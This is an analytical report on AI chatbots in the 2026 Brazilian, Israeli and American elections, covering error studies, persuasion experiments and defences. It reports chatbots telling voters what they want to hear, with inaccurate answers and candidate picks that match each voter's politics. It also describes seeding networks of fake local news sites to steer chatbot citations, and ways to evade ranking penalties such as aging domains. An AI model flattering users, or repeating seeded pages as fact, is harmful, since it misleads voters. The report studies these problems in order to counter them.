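The most detailed figures on wrong answers come from Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability. Its August report, *Artificial Hallucinations in Brazil*, used three invented voters: one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated preference. Between 24 June and 1 July, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions on behalf of each voter. The questions covered voting rules, candidates, conspiracy theories and election news. The researchers checked the answers against electoral law, court decisions, official information and press reports.

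*Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that 24 percent of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly incorrect, compared with 12 percent each for ChatGPT and Grok and 8 percent for Gemini. With three voters and 25 questions, there would be 75 answers per chatbot. But all four rates are multiples of 4 percent, or one question in 25, so the researchers probably gave each chatbot a single grade per question. If so, Meta AI got six questions at least partly wrong, ChatGPT and Grok three each, and Gemini two.

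The study used too few questions to rank the chatbots reliably. If Meta AI and Gemini were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap as wide as six to two about one time in four. The study is better evidence that all four chatbots made mistakes about the election than that one was safer than another.

Two of Meta AI's errors favoured opposite political sides. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), a newspaper editorial about the study, reports that Meta AI denied that former president Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted or jailed over the attempted coup, though he had been both. The chatbot also claimed that a congressional inquiry into organised crime had confirmed payments between Flávio Bolsonaro and the banker Daniel Vorcaro, but the inquiry had closed months before the connection between the two men became public.

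The first error seems to come from outdated training data, as did ChatGPT's denial that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. The second links two real subjects with an invented finding. A seeded page could cause either kind of mistake, but the published examples contain no evidence that one did.

The candidate recommendations mostly followed the voter's profile. Grok told the progressive voter to choose Lula and the conservative voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro, adding that a vote for Lula made no sense for someone with conservative views. Someone building pages to influence chatbots would want them to recommend the same candidate to every voter.

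Research on other models suggests where this behaviour comes from. Agência FAPESP, the news service of a research foundation in the state of São Paulo, describes a test of 21 language models, published in *Scientific Reports* in May. All of them moved their answers towards the user's stated politics, some much more than others. When the user gave no political views, all but Grok 4.1 scored left of the midpoint on the researchers' scale, though some only just. A chatbot can therefore steer a voter, or at least encourage one, even if nobody has tampered with its sources.

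The OECD's incident database lists the Ekō findings as actual harm. But its entry, *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, is an AI-generated summary, and the voters in the study were fictional. Ekō showed how the chatbots would answer, but not how many Brazilians had asked similar questions or acted on the replies.

Larger tests followed in September. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reports on 1,679 conversations with Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok, which produced 18,360 answers, or about 11 per conversation. These tools also suggested candidates. Long conversations resemble the way people use chatbots more closely than single questions do, and they give a chatbot more chances to answer less cautiously than it did at first.

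On the same day, Mori (2026) reported in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that the research centre InternetLab had found AI tools reinforcing distrust of the electoral system. The Brazilian Report describes chatbots that mostly got election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines. These three articles may concern the same study, so they shouldn't be treated as independent confirmations, although Panho names six systems and The Brazilian Report counts eight.

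### Voting machines and synthetic Bolsonaros

The doubts about voting machines repeated Brazil's most familiar election falsehood. *Election fake news targets electronic voting, study says* (Carvalho, 2026) reports that more than 45 percent of the false election content shared in recent cycles attacked the electronic machines, which Brazil has used for 30 years. The figure comes from a survey by Projeto Confia, part of the Pact for Democracy coalition. The TSE had earlier barred Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false information about the voting system during the 2022 campaign.

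Years of such claims have left a great deal of text online, along with official replies and fact checks. A chatbot that tries to balance the claims against the rebuttals can make a debunked accusation sound like an open question, much as Copilot's answers did when they presented Pravda stories as one side of "conflicting reports". This could happen even if nobody built a new website.

AI-made images and videos added to the older material. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that AI-made fakes in data from the fact-checking agency Lupa rose 308 percent, slightly more than quadrupling. Lupa and the São Paulo college FAAP then counted at least 40 AI-made political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026, before the official campaign. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead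 of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that some contained false information about the election itself and that detection tools often failed to identify them.

Some of the material came openly from politicians. *‘Digital Armies’ and Disinformation* (Orr Bueno, 2026) reports that in July an AI-generated avatar of Jair Bolsonaro addressed a rally in São Paulo for his son Flávio's presidential campaign. Flávio also shared a video that mixed real news footage with AI images of Lula among armed criminals. Her Campus, a student magazine, says the video carried a watermark. A count of "deepfakes" can include both the avatar, which promoted a candidate, and the video, which used invented scenes to attack an opponent.

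The Brazilian courts have more experience with this kind of content than with chatbots. Her Campus reports that in the first half of 2024, before the campaign period for the municipal elections, they judged 43 cases about the use of AI and found the use irregular in nearly a third. A court can watch a video and order its removal, but only one user sees a chatbot's answer, and it may be different the next time.

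Advertising gave false claims another route to voters, one that didn't depend on a chatbot finding them on a website. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes 15 test advertisements in Portuguese, all containing election disinformation, that researchers submitted to Facebook. Meta's checks missed more than half. Seven of the 15 gave false information that could have interfered with voting, such as the wrong date or the wrong candidates. The researchers hadn't verified the account's identity and weren't in Brazil, which might have prompted closer checks.

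### The warning in the Times of Israel

Semafor cited the Times of Israel for a warning from experts that chatbots could steer opinions and discourage turnout. The publicly available wording is Emarat Al Youm's Arabic translation, which is hard to match with an English original. Two pieces on the Times of Israel's site are plausible sources, but neither can be confirmed.

An article by Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a specialist in technology and democracy at the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, discusses turnout and warns of a race to poison, bias or exploit chatbots. Shwartz Altshuler argues that election law never defined interference in the digital age, that officials look at single pieces of content and miss the wider system, and that platforms respond only after the vote. She adds that parties sometimes find it convenient to benefit from the problem. She cites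 Section 122 of the Knesset Elections Law, which bans using curses, boycotts and amulets to influence voters, as an example of outdated law.

She had also predicted, in Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI’s potential to disrupt Israel’s next election* (2025), that Israelis would ask chatbots whether to vote at all as well as whom to vote for. Her prediction is based on how people use chatbots and doesn't depend on anyone having seeded them. A chatbot could lower turnout by giving a wrong date or polling place. It might also agree with a user who says that voting is pointless, which would fit the accommodating behaviour of the 21 models, although that study measured political views, not advice about turnout.

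*AI chatbots are telling Israeli voters exactly what they want to hear*, in The Times of Israel, describes an experiment by Chatoptic, an Israeli start-up that normally measures how visible brands are in chatbots' answers. Chatoptic created 26 fictional voters, including a farmer in the north, a young woman in Tel Aviv, and ultra-Orthodox and Arab citizens, and had each one interview ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Gemini. It then analysed 7,051 quotations from the responses.

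Pavel Israelsky, one of Chatoptic's founders, told the newspaper that chatbots would not recommend a party when asked directly, but did when asked indirectly, for example when asked which parties prioritize the cost of living. This matches the Brazilian experience. It also shows that a ban on recommendations is hard to define, because a voter may reasonably want to know which parties care most about prices.

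Chatoptic reported that 84 percent of the answers relied on Israeli news sites, while social media made up only 4 percent of the sources. Israelsky saw some protection in this, since anyone can invent social media posts but only a newspaper's staff can change what it publishes. That protection holds only if the chatbot can distinguish an established outlet from a new site with a similar name. The builder of the American network didn't need access to a real newspaper, only websites that looked like newspapers to a chatbot.

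The article also warns that a chatbot could pass on the slant of a real outlet with a clear political agenda, and gives the television station Channel 14 as an example. This would count as seeding only if the station published with chatbots in mind, but the effect on voters could be much the same either way.

Chatoptic sells services related to GEO, so it benefits from concern about chatbots' answers. Its experiment is still the closest thing to a public test of what chatbots told Israeli voters. It measured recommendations and sources, but not how often chatbots got facts wrong in Hebrew or Arabic. Arabic-speaking citizens might get worse information than Hebrew speakers about the same party, which researchers could test by asking each question in both languages.

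### How many Israelis might ask

The Times of Israel and Kennedy both cite a survey in which a quarter of Israelis were considering using AI to decide how to vote. JNS reports that the Israel Internet Association surveyed 1,005 adult internet users, chosen to represent the Jewish and Arab population. For a sample of that size, the margin of error on a 25 percent result is just under three percentage points.

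The wording adds more uncertainty than the sampling. Calcalist's *AI Enters the Israeli Election* describes the quarter as people considering AI tools "or another online service", which could include a questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Considering a tool is also different from using it, so the share who consulted a chatbot was probably well below a quarter.

Concern about false content was much more widespread. About 71 percent of respondents said they came across fake election news frequently or occasionally, and about 15 percent said they had seen none. Respondents judged for themselves what was fake, and partisans often call accurate reports fake when they dislike them.

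### What Israeli officials did

Israel's Central Elections Committee relied more on labels and requests than on a ban like Brazil's. Temporary regulations from its chairman, Justice Noam Sohlberg, required labels on campaign material that was digitally created or substantially altered, according to The Jerusalem Post. A senior committee official also asked technology companies to keep their chatbots from recommending how to vote, Walla reports. Kennedy adds that the committee acknowledged that a labelled fake can leave a lasting impression.

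Other measures dealt with conventional interference. Al-Monitor (2026) describes instructions of 4 August that stopped party representatives at polling stations from using apps to report who had voted. The police warned companies specialising in social media promotion against fake accounts, bots and coordinated campaigns for political parties, and said that helping to hide a client could make them liable. ynetnews' *Israel Police warns tech firms against election influence operations* reports that the warning came in a letter from Boaz Balat, head of the Investigations and Intelligence Division. A firm that secretly built fake newspapers for a party would presumably also have had reason to worry.

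Official bodies had doubted Israel's readiness. In July, the Knesset's research centre warned that AI made it easy to create thousands of fake accounts and personalised false news, as ynet's *הכנסת מזהירה* ("The Knesset warns") reports. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, published a special report that month on foreign influence online, including gaps in monitoring and in cooperation between agencies.

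Likud, Netanyahu's party, reportedly considered the more direct approach of running its own chatbot. The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media watchdog, asks how anyone could enforce rules on election propaganda in private conversations. If a party's chatbot carried the party's name, users would at least know whose views they were getting. Running its own chatbot would also let a party control every answer, which it cannot do by seeding content for other chatbots.

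### Images, accounts and election-day rumours in Israel

Researchers at the Open University of Israel examined more than 50,000 social media posts by politicians and parties. Kennedy reports that almost 15 percent contained AI-generated deepfakes. Likud had the highest share, at just under a third of its posts, and Netanyahu used AI in more than a quarter of his.

Some of the images Kennedy describes could not have fooled anyone, although most definitions of a deepfake involve deception. One showed Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's main challenger, carrying a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, who leads the Arab party Ra'am. Another showed Eisenkot as a character in the video game Grand Theft Auto, stealing votes from the right and delivering them to Arab politicians. Both illustrated the campaign's central charge that Eisenkot would govern at the mercy of Arab parties. Likud put the same message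 on billboards reading "the Right or Palestine", one of which appears in The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026).

The most bitter dispute was over a Likud video in which a fake Eisenkot turned away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt and embraced Abbas. Critics thought the figure looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in December 2023. The Jerusalem Post reports that Likud denied intending any resemblance and replaced the figure with a woman. Likud accounts had also posted a fake image of two other opponents, Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Elections in the AI Era* cites that image in calling for a ban on such material. The Straits Times reports that both political camps used inflammatory clips and slogans.

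Ifigenia Moutzi, who studies disinformation, told Kennedy that AI-made election posts had received nearly three times as many likes as other posts since the start of October. Netanyahu has a large following and uses AI often, so his posts could raise the average for AI content even if his followers didn't care how he made them.

Fake accounts resembled the American websites more closely in that their operators hid behind false identities. The watchdog group FakeReporter found more than 100 fictitious Instagram profiles posing as Israelis. The profiles' posts attacked the far-right minister Bezalel Smotrich, the former general Ofer Winter and Channel 14, and praised Smotrich's rival Itamar Ben Gvir. Blizovsky (2026) reports in *לא רק דיפ־פייק* ("Not only deepfakes") that the researchers noticed links to accounts connected with Ben Gvir's party, but cautions that this doesn't prove who ordered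 or paid for the network.

Blizovsky applies the same caution to messages saying that all politicians are corrupt and voting is useless. Such a message might be a sincere opinion, organised propaganda or foreign interference, and a party that would gain from low turnout didn't necessarily write it. The clearest documented use of AI to discourage voting was in the United States in 2024, when thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling them to skip the primary. Even in that case, nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call.

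FakeReporter had also warned of foreign "sleeper" accounts that behaved like ordinary Israelis. One was an Iranian-run fan group for a member of the Knesset, which remained online after repeated alerts to Meta, according to ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. On election day, FakeReporter recorded AI-generated images, false reports of fraud at polling stations and suspected Iranian interference. Kahan (2026), in *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that weren't, ballots that weren't spoiled"), reports that the findings included posts shared by the prime minister. Such rumours last only a few hours, so social media suits them better than web pages written for chatbots to retrieve.

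### Fewer obscure races

The electoral systems may explain part of the difference from the United States. The American network promoted candidates for single House districts, courts and city councils, where a few pages could fill a data void. Israelis vote for national party lists, so a fake local newspaper has no district to specialise in, and reporters cover every serious party at length. Anyone seeding content there would have to target narrow questions about well-known parties.

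Brazil offers these websites more openings than Israel does. The presidential race receives heavy coverage, but thousands of candidates run for the lower house and the state assemblies, each competing across a whole state, and most attract little attention. A chatbot is more likely to depend on one or two pages when it answers questions about them than when it compares Lula with Flávio Bolsonaro. ITS Rio began with the presidential race and five governorships and planned to add candidates for Congress later.

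In the American campaign, the websites appeared alongside plenty of ordinary AI content. Blizovsky cites the Wesleyan Media Project's count of at least 164 political advertisements made or improved with AI for the midterms, with estimated spending of almost $80 million. About 69 percent did not disclose the use of AI. Some of the advertisements may have used it only for a background or an animation.

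### Whether smaller languages are easier to seed

A language with fewer web pages could make seeding cheaper. Suppose a question has n relevant independent pages, and a builder wants seeded pages to make up a fraction f of everything relevant. The number needed is

s = nf / (1 − f)

To supply half the pages, the builder needs 40 if 40 independent ones exist, but only four if four exist. If the search engine ranks all the pages equally and the chatbot picks from them at random, the builder can supply the same share of the chatbot's sources with a tenth as many pages in the second case. Language models can produce text in Hebrew or Portuguese for little more than it costs in English, so writing in those languages would cancel out little of the saving.

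This remains a hypothesis, because no one has planted comparable pages in several languages and measured how often chatbots used them. Any effect would also depend on how many pages address a particular question, which can differ a lot from what the language's number of speakers would suggest. Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Portuguese, which has over 200 million, but Chatoptic's figures suggest that chatbots had plenty of Hebrew or other Israeli news to draw on for national politics. An English question about a Michigan city council may have fewer good pages than a Hebrew question about the cost of living.

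Chatbots can also search in one language and answer in another, which would weaken the advantage. The Latvian study and its Swedish companion suggest that not every small language is exposed, though neither looked for newly built partisan sites.

Arabic-language questions about Israeli parties might be a better test of the hypothesis. The Arabic web is very large, but relatively little of it covers the housing or policing plans of parties in the Knesset, and media in several countries publish about Israel in Arabic for their own reasons. ISD has compared 2,400 chatbot answers about the American elections in English and Spanish, and the same design would work for Hebrew and Arabic. Researchers would also have to count the reliable pages available for each question, then check whether chatbots cited weak or newly created sites more often where that number was low.

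## How much the seeded answers could move voters

A seeded page can change a vote only if a voter asks a chatbot about the race, the chatbot uses the page, and the answer changes the voter's mind. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of the gain in a candidate's share of the vote:

E = a × c × d

Here, a is the share of voters who ask a chatbot about the race, c is the share of answers that use a seeded page, and d is the average change in the candidate's vote share among people who receive such an answer. Researchers have measured something close to each factor, but in different places and among different people.

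### How many voters ask

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21 percent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 10 percent had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September.

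Pew got a much lower figure a few weeks later. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent of 5,273 adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the elections. The wording can explain the 13-point gap, which is too large to be sampling error. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and people often don't do what they plan. Pew's survey was also too early to count anyone who first asked a chatbot in the last two weeks before the vote.

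Results from other surveys vary with the question asked. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found in March that about 56 percent of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44 percent did so at least occasionally. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13 percent got news from them. In May, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15 percent of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to do so.

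All these figures are too high for *a* because they cover politics or the election in general. The 21 percent could include a Texan who asked about James Talarico's Senate campaign but never about a House race.

AI summaries in search results would add people who hadn't chosen to consult AI to the audience, but NPR found none of the American network's sites in those summaries when it tested them in late October.

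### What the persuasion experiments found

The best evidence on changing minds comes from two papers published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. David Rand, who studies persuasion at Cornell University, was a senior author of both. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes their designs and main results.

The researchers in the *Nature* study recruited 2,306 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and then rated the candidates again. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the conversations.

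The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand called this "not a huge effect", though the 3.9-point shift was about four times what earlier studies had found for traditional advertisements. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

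A voter's rating of a candidate can change without changing their vote. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 out of 100 on Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. But News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, also changed their stated voting intention. These shares happen to be close to the shifts on the scale, which makes the scale a less unreasonable stand-in for votes.

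The *Science* study was far larger but concerned policies rather than candidates. In an early version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

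Most of the persuasion came from checkable claims. Across the persuasion strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The claims didn't have to be true, and almost 30 percent were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month, and News Central TV reports about a third for the American experiment. This fading matters little if a voter encounters a seeded page in the last week of a campaign.

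*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) assigned each participant one of eight real British petitions and had a model try to persuade them to sign it. It counted only people who completed every step of signing, and found sizable effects. Signing a petition is easier than abandoning a party, however, so the result is stronger evidence about whether persuasion leads to action than about how many votes would change.

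### A persuader and a slanted source

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take, but someone who builds a fake newspaper can't do that. When a voter asks ChatGPT about affordability in Michigan's 4th District, the model receives the question and some web pages, and its developer has usually trained it to avoid taking sides. The model may add the opponent's position or ignore the page's conclusion, as it did some of the times NPR repeated its questions about Sean McCann.

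A single answer is also much shorter than a nine-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this difference by giving some participants a 200-word persuasive message instead of a chat. Conversations with one model moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more than its message did, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. For a second model, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52 percent, which implies almost the same effect for the message alone.

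The message therefore had about 67 to 70 percent of the effect of a conversation. If the ratio held for American presidential candidates, a single message would move likely Trump voters by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Three points is a high estimate of the effect of one answer in a well-known race, because even this message came from a model that was trying to persuade.

The content of the seeded pages is another reason to expect a smaller effect. Calling a candidate "the stronger choice" on housing supplies no facts, and the chatbots in the *Nature* study became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The Kalamazoo Beacon's stories about McCann probably gave a model more facts to use.

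Another difference could make seeded answers more persuasive. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A voter who asks a chatbot a plain question expects information and may be less guarded. But Waldron mentions a separate study in which AI arguments against conspiracy theories worked even when people thought they came from a human expert, so the argument may matter more than who people think is making it.

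Research on voice assistants comes closer to the experience of asking one question and hearing one answer. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested how well an assistant could persuade 1,138 eligible American voters, and describes the effect in its subtitle as "a powerful new form of influence". The participants were not a representative sample of the electorate, since they came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 49 percent called themselves liberal while 21 percent called themselves conservative.

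### A rough estimate

Suppose that 21 percent of voters ask a chatbot about a race, that 22 percent of the answers use a seeded page, and that each such answer moves the vote by 3 points:

E = 0.21 × 0.22 × 3 = 0.14 points

In a House district where 250,000 people vote, that is about 350 votes. If they all come from the opponent, the gap between the candidates changes by twice as much, or about 700 votes.

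The inputs don't really belong in the same calculation. The 21 percent comes from a survey that asked adults about any race. The 22 percent is how often ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, which wasn't a fake newspaper, in The Washington Post's first round of tests. The 3 points come from experiments with chatbots that argued for a candidate, and apply mainly to people who opposed that candidate at the start. Those who already supported the candidate became only slightly more favourable, and most of them would have voted for the candidate anyway.

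The multiplication also assumes that people who ask chatbots are as persuadable as everyone else. They could be easier to persuade if they ask because they are undecided, or harder if they follow politics closely. It counts each voter once, though some would ask several questions and see the same site again.

For most races, then, 0.14 points is probably too high, but it isn't a strict upper limit. This table varies the inputs for the same district of 250,000 voters:

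| Case | Voters who ask | Answers using a seeded page | Shift per answer | Effect on vote share | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 4% | 1 point | 0.003 points | 8 |
| Starting estimate | 21% | 22% | 3 points | 0.14 points | 350 |
| Race the network covered | 21% | 51% | 3 points | 0.32 points | 800 |
| Same race, with the shift found in Canada and Poland | 21% | 51% | 10 points | 1.07 points | 2,700 |

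The 4 percent is how often ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round, and the 51 percent is how often it cited the fake local news sites in NPR's test. Applying the 51 percent to every voter assumes that they all asked ChatGPT. If half used Gemini or another chatbot that didn't cite the sites, the last two effects would fall to 0.16 and 0.54 points.

The votes gained differ by a factor of more than 300 between the top and bottom rows. Most of that difference comes from the citation rate and the shift per answer, because the survey figures differ by less than a factor of three. Better polling on chatbot use would therefore do little to narrow the range.

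Even the starting estimate would matter in a very close race. In 2022, Lauren Boebert won Colorado's 3rd District by 546 votes out of about 327,000. Moving 0.14% of those votes from one candidate to the other would have changed the gap by about 900 votes. Only a handful of the 435 House races are that close in any election, and the builder of a network can't know in September exactly which ones they will be. Covering many races, as VisionHeight's network did, is an inexpensive way to deal with that uncertainty.

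### Errors that nobody planted

Chatbots also mislead voters even without seeded pages. ISD tested this in June 2026 with 2,400 answers from six models, covering ten states in English and Spanish. Three-quarters of the questions covered ordinary topics such as registration, identification and postal voting. The rest were leading questions built around false claims or past controversies.

Twenty-nine percent of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. ISD considered 12 percent outdated or inaccurate enough to meaningfully mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, which is one day late. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent of its answers accurate and complete.

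The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. The models were better at rejecting well-known falsehoods than at stating current deadlines, and none affirmed the misleading claims in the leading questions more than 4 percent of the time.

ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average. It also asked each question only once per model and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use.

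A later test gave a similar result. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports on research for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics in October. Fourteen percent of the answers were wrong or outdated, with rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

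Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives a higher figure from a study by Forum AI, in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error. Longer answers had more chances to include one. The study also reported that 90 percent of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure counts a wrong date the same as a weak source.

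The effect of these errors can be roughly compared with that of seeding. In the AP-NORC survey, 12 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each asked one question and 14 percent got a wrong or outdated answer, about 1.7 percent of adults would be affected. Most would find the right information elsewhere or never need the detail that was wrong. If one in 20 of those affected failed to vote as a result, the electorate would lose 0.08 percent of its voters, or about 210 people in a district with 250,000 prospective voters.

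Those 210 would include supporters of both candidates. If 55 percent of them favoured one side, that candidate would lose only 21 more votes than the opponent. Seeded pages could affect the result more even if they changed fewer votes, because the pages all favour the same side. The wrong deadline is still the more serious failure for the person turned away at a polling station.

### The sceptics and local races

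Fears about AI's effect on elections probably go beyond what the evidence supports. After the 2024 US presidential election, the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably altered the result, though it noted that data on voters' behaviour was scarce. Political persuasion is difficult in general. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections was zero.

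A field experiment of that kind measures effects in a real campaign, where a rival campaign responds and voters can ignore both. People in the chatbot experiments were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with AI outside a survey, and Rand makes a similar point in Waldron. Sixty-three percent of adults told Verasight that they would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

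This is a strong case for doubting that seeded pages changed votes for the Senate, where most people know which party they prefer and have seen months of coverage. The case is weaker for a city council or judicial seat. Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. According to Scientific American, the largest shift in the chatbot research also came on a ballot measure, among about 500 people who discussed legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts, and people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

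Voters may also have more reason to consult a chatbot about an obscure race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that before a local school board election, Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum to a chatbot and asked which candidates most closely matched his views. Giving the chatbot its source avoided the risk that it would find a seeded page, but few voters would go to that trouble.

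Seeded answers could matter in a small electorate. Suppose 10,000 people vote for one council seat, 8 percent ask a chatbot about it, and half of those use ChatGPT. NPR found that ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report in every answer about the five Michigan council candidates. A 10-point shift among the 400 ChatGPT users would gain the promoted candidate 40 votes, or 0.4 points, and council races are sometimes closer than that. The 8 percent figure is the doubtful assumption, because people who know little about a council race often leave that part of the ballot blank.

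### What the election results can show

A promoted candidate's win or loss on 3 November is almost no evidence of whether the seeded answers moved voters, since the national mood, the candidates and their spending all have much larger effects. The builder may also have favoured candidates with a good chance of winning, which would make the network look effective even if nobody read it.

Comparing many promoted candidates with similar ones the network ignored would be fairer. But suppose an analyst can predict a candidate's vote share to within a standard deviation of 3 points. For an effect E to stand out as twice its standard error, the number of promoted candidates would have to be about

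n = (2 × 3 / E)²

This assumes the comparison group is much larger. With E at 0.14 points, n is about 1,800, more than four times the number of House seats. With E at 1.07 points, n is only 31. The vote totals could therefore help rule out the highest estimate in the table but not the starting one. OpenAI's logs would be more informative because they could show how many people asked about each candidate and how often the answers cited the network.

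## What AI companies, regulators and researchers can do

OpenAI might also be able to tell from its logs whether somebody used ChatGPT to write the network's pages. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) forbids customers to use the company's products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, or to deceive people about the origin of AI-made content. A fake newspaper full of "stronger choice" sentences would probably break both rules, and OpenAI could close the account that produced them. But nobody has shown which model wrote the pages, or whether they came from a simple template. A builder can also avoid OpenAI's rules by privately running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

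A model's refusals are unlikely to stop this work. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content. A sentence praising Ruth Castellan on housing is ordinary campaign content. Publishing it in a fake newspaper makes it deceptive, but the user may never tell the model where it will appear.

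### Keeping the pages out of search results

Search engines can rank a site lower when it is new and no established site links to it. Chatbots that rely on those engines would then probably retrieve the site less often. NPR's July experiment gives some support for this, because state-controlled and state-aligned media appeared at about the same rate in AI citations as in ordinary search links.

A builder could respond by registering 37 domains now and letting them age until the 2028 election, which would cost roughly $1,000 at about $13.50 a year per domain. Buying the expired domain of a closed newspaper would be quicker and might come with old links.

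A rule that marks down new domains would be harder on honest start-ups. A reporter who opens a site after the town's paper closes also has a new domain and few links, and may be the only person covering the council. Domain age is therefore a fairer signal when combined with others, such as a hidden owner, registration in a batch with other sites, and coverage of only one candidate.

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or a program writes them. The American network may well have broken this rule, but Google acted only after one of the network's sites had reached the first page of Google's results.

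A site could get around the rule by publishing less, as the Kalamazoo Beacon did. A strict rule could also catch useful sites that repeat a format, such as a directory with one page per candidate or a newspaper that posts results for every precinct.

The third option is an exclusion list, a set of sites that a chatbot's search must skip. The Global Disinformation Index proposes a continually updated list of sites attributed to hostile states, but calls this a partial solution. In its own test, such a list kept the sites out of Claude's searches but did not reduce Claude's agreement with their claims.

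A list might work better against the American network than against Russian claims, which appear on many sites and would remain on some if others were removed. No outside site is known to have copied the American network's "stronger choice" pages.

It would still have come late, because VisionHeight published its findings 29 days after the sites went up and only 20 days before the election. If a network runs for T days and a list adds it after L days, the list covers this share of the campaign:

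1 − L / T

With L at 29 and T at 49, the share is 41 percent. The share of affected answers would probably be higher, since more people look up candidates as the vote approaches. But the calculation assumes every company updated its list on the day VisionHeight published, and ChatGPT was still citing the sites more than a week later.

### Who would decide the lists

The Global Disinformation Index earns money by licensing an exclusion list, so it has an interest in recommending one. It has also faced repeated allegations of political bias, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article. The American government used an immigration policy to bar its chief executive, Clare Melford, from the country. A federal court later stayed that policy, the group reported in July 2026. A chatbot company that adopted the group's list would be taking a side in this dispute, however good the list is.

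Anyone compiling a list of sites for chatbots to exclude has a fairly clear test when a site has been attributed to a foreign state. The American sites had no known owner, so they would have to be judged on other grounds. Partisanship is a bad criterion because it would exclude openly political magazines and depend on someone's view of what is neutral. A false claim of independence, a concealed common owner and links among supposedly separate outlets are better criteria because outsiders can check the evidence. These criteria would apply equally to the sites that promoted Democrats in 2026 and to One Nation's six Republican sites.

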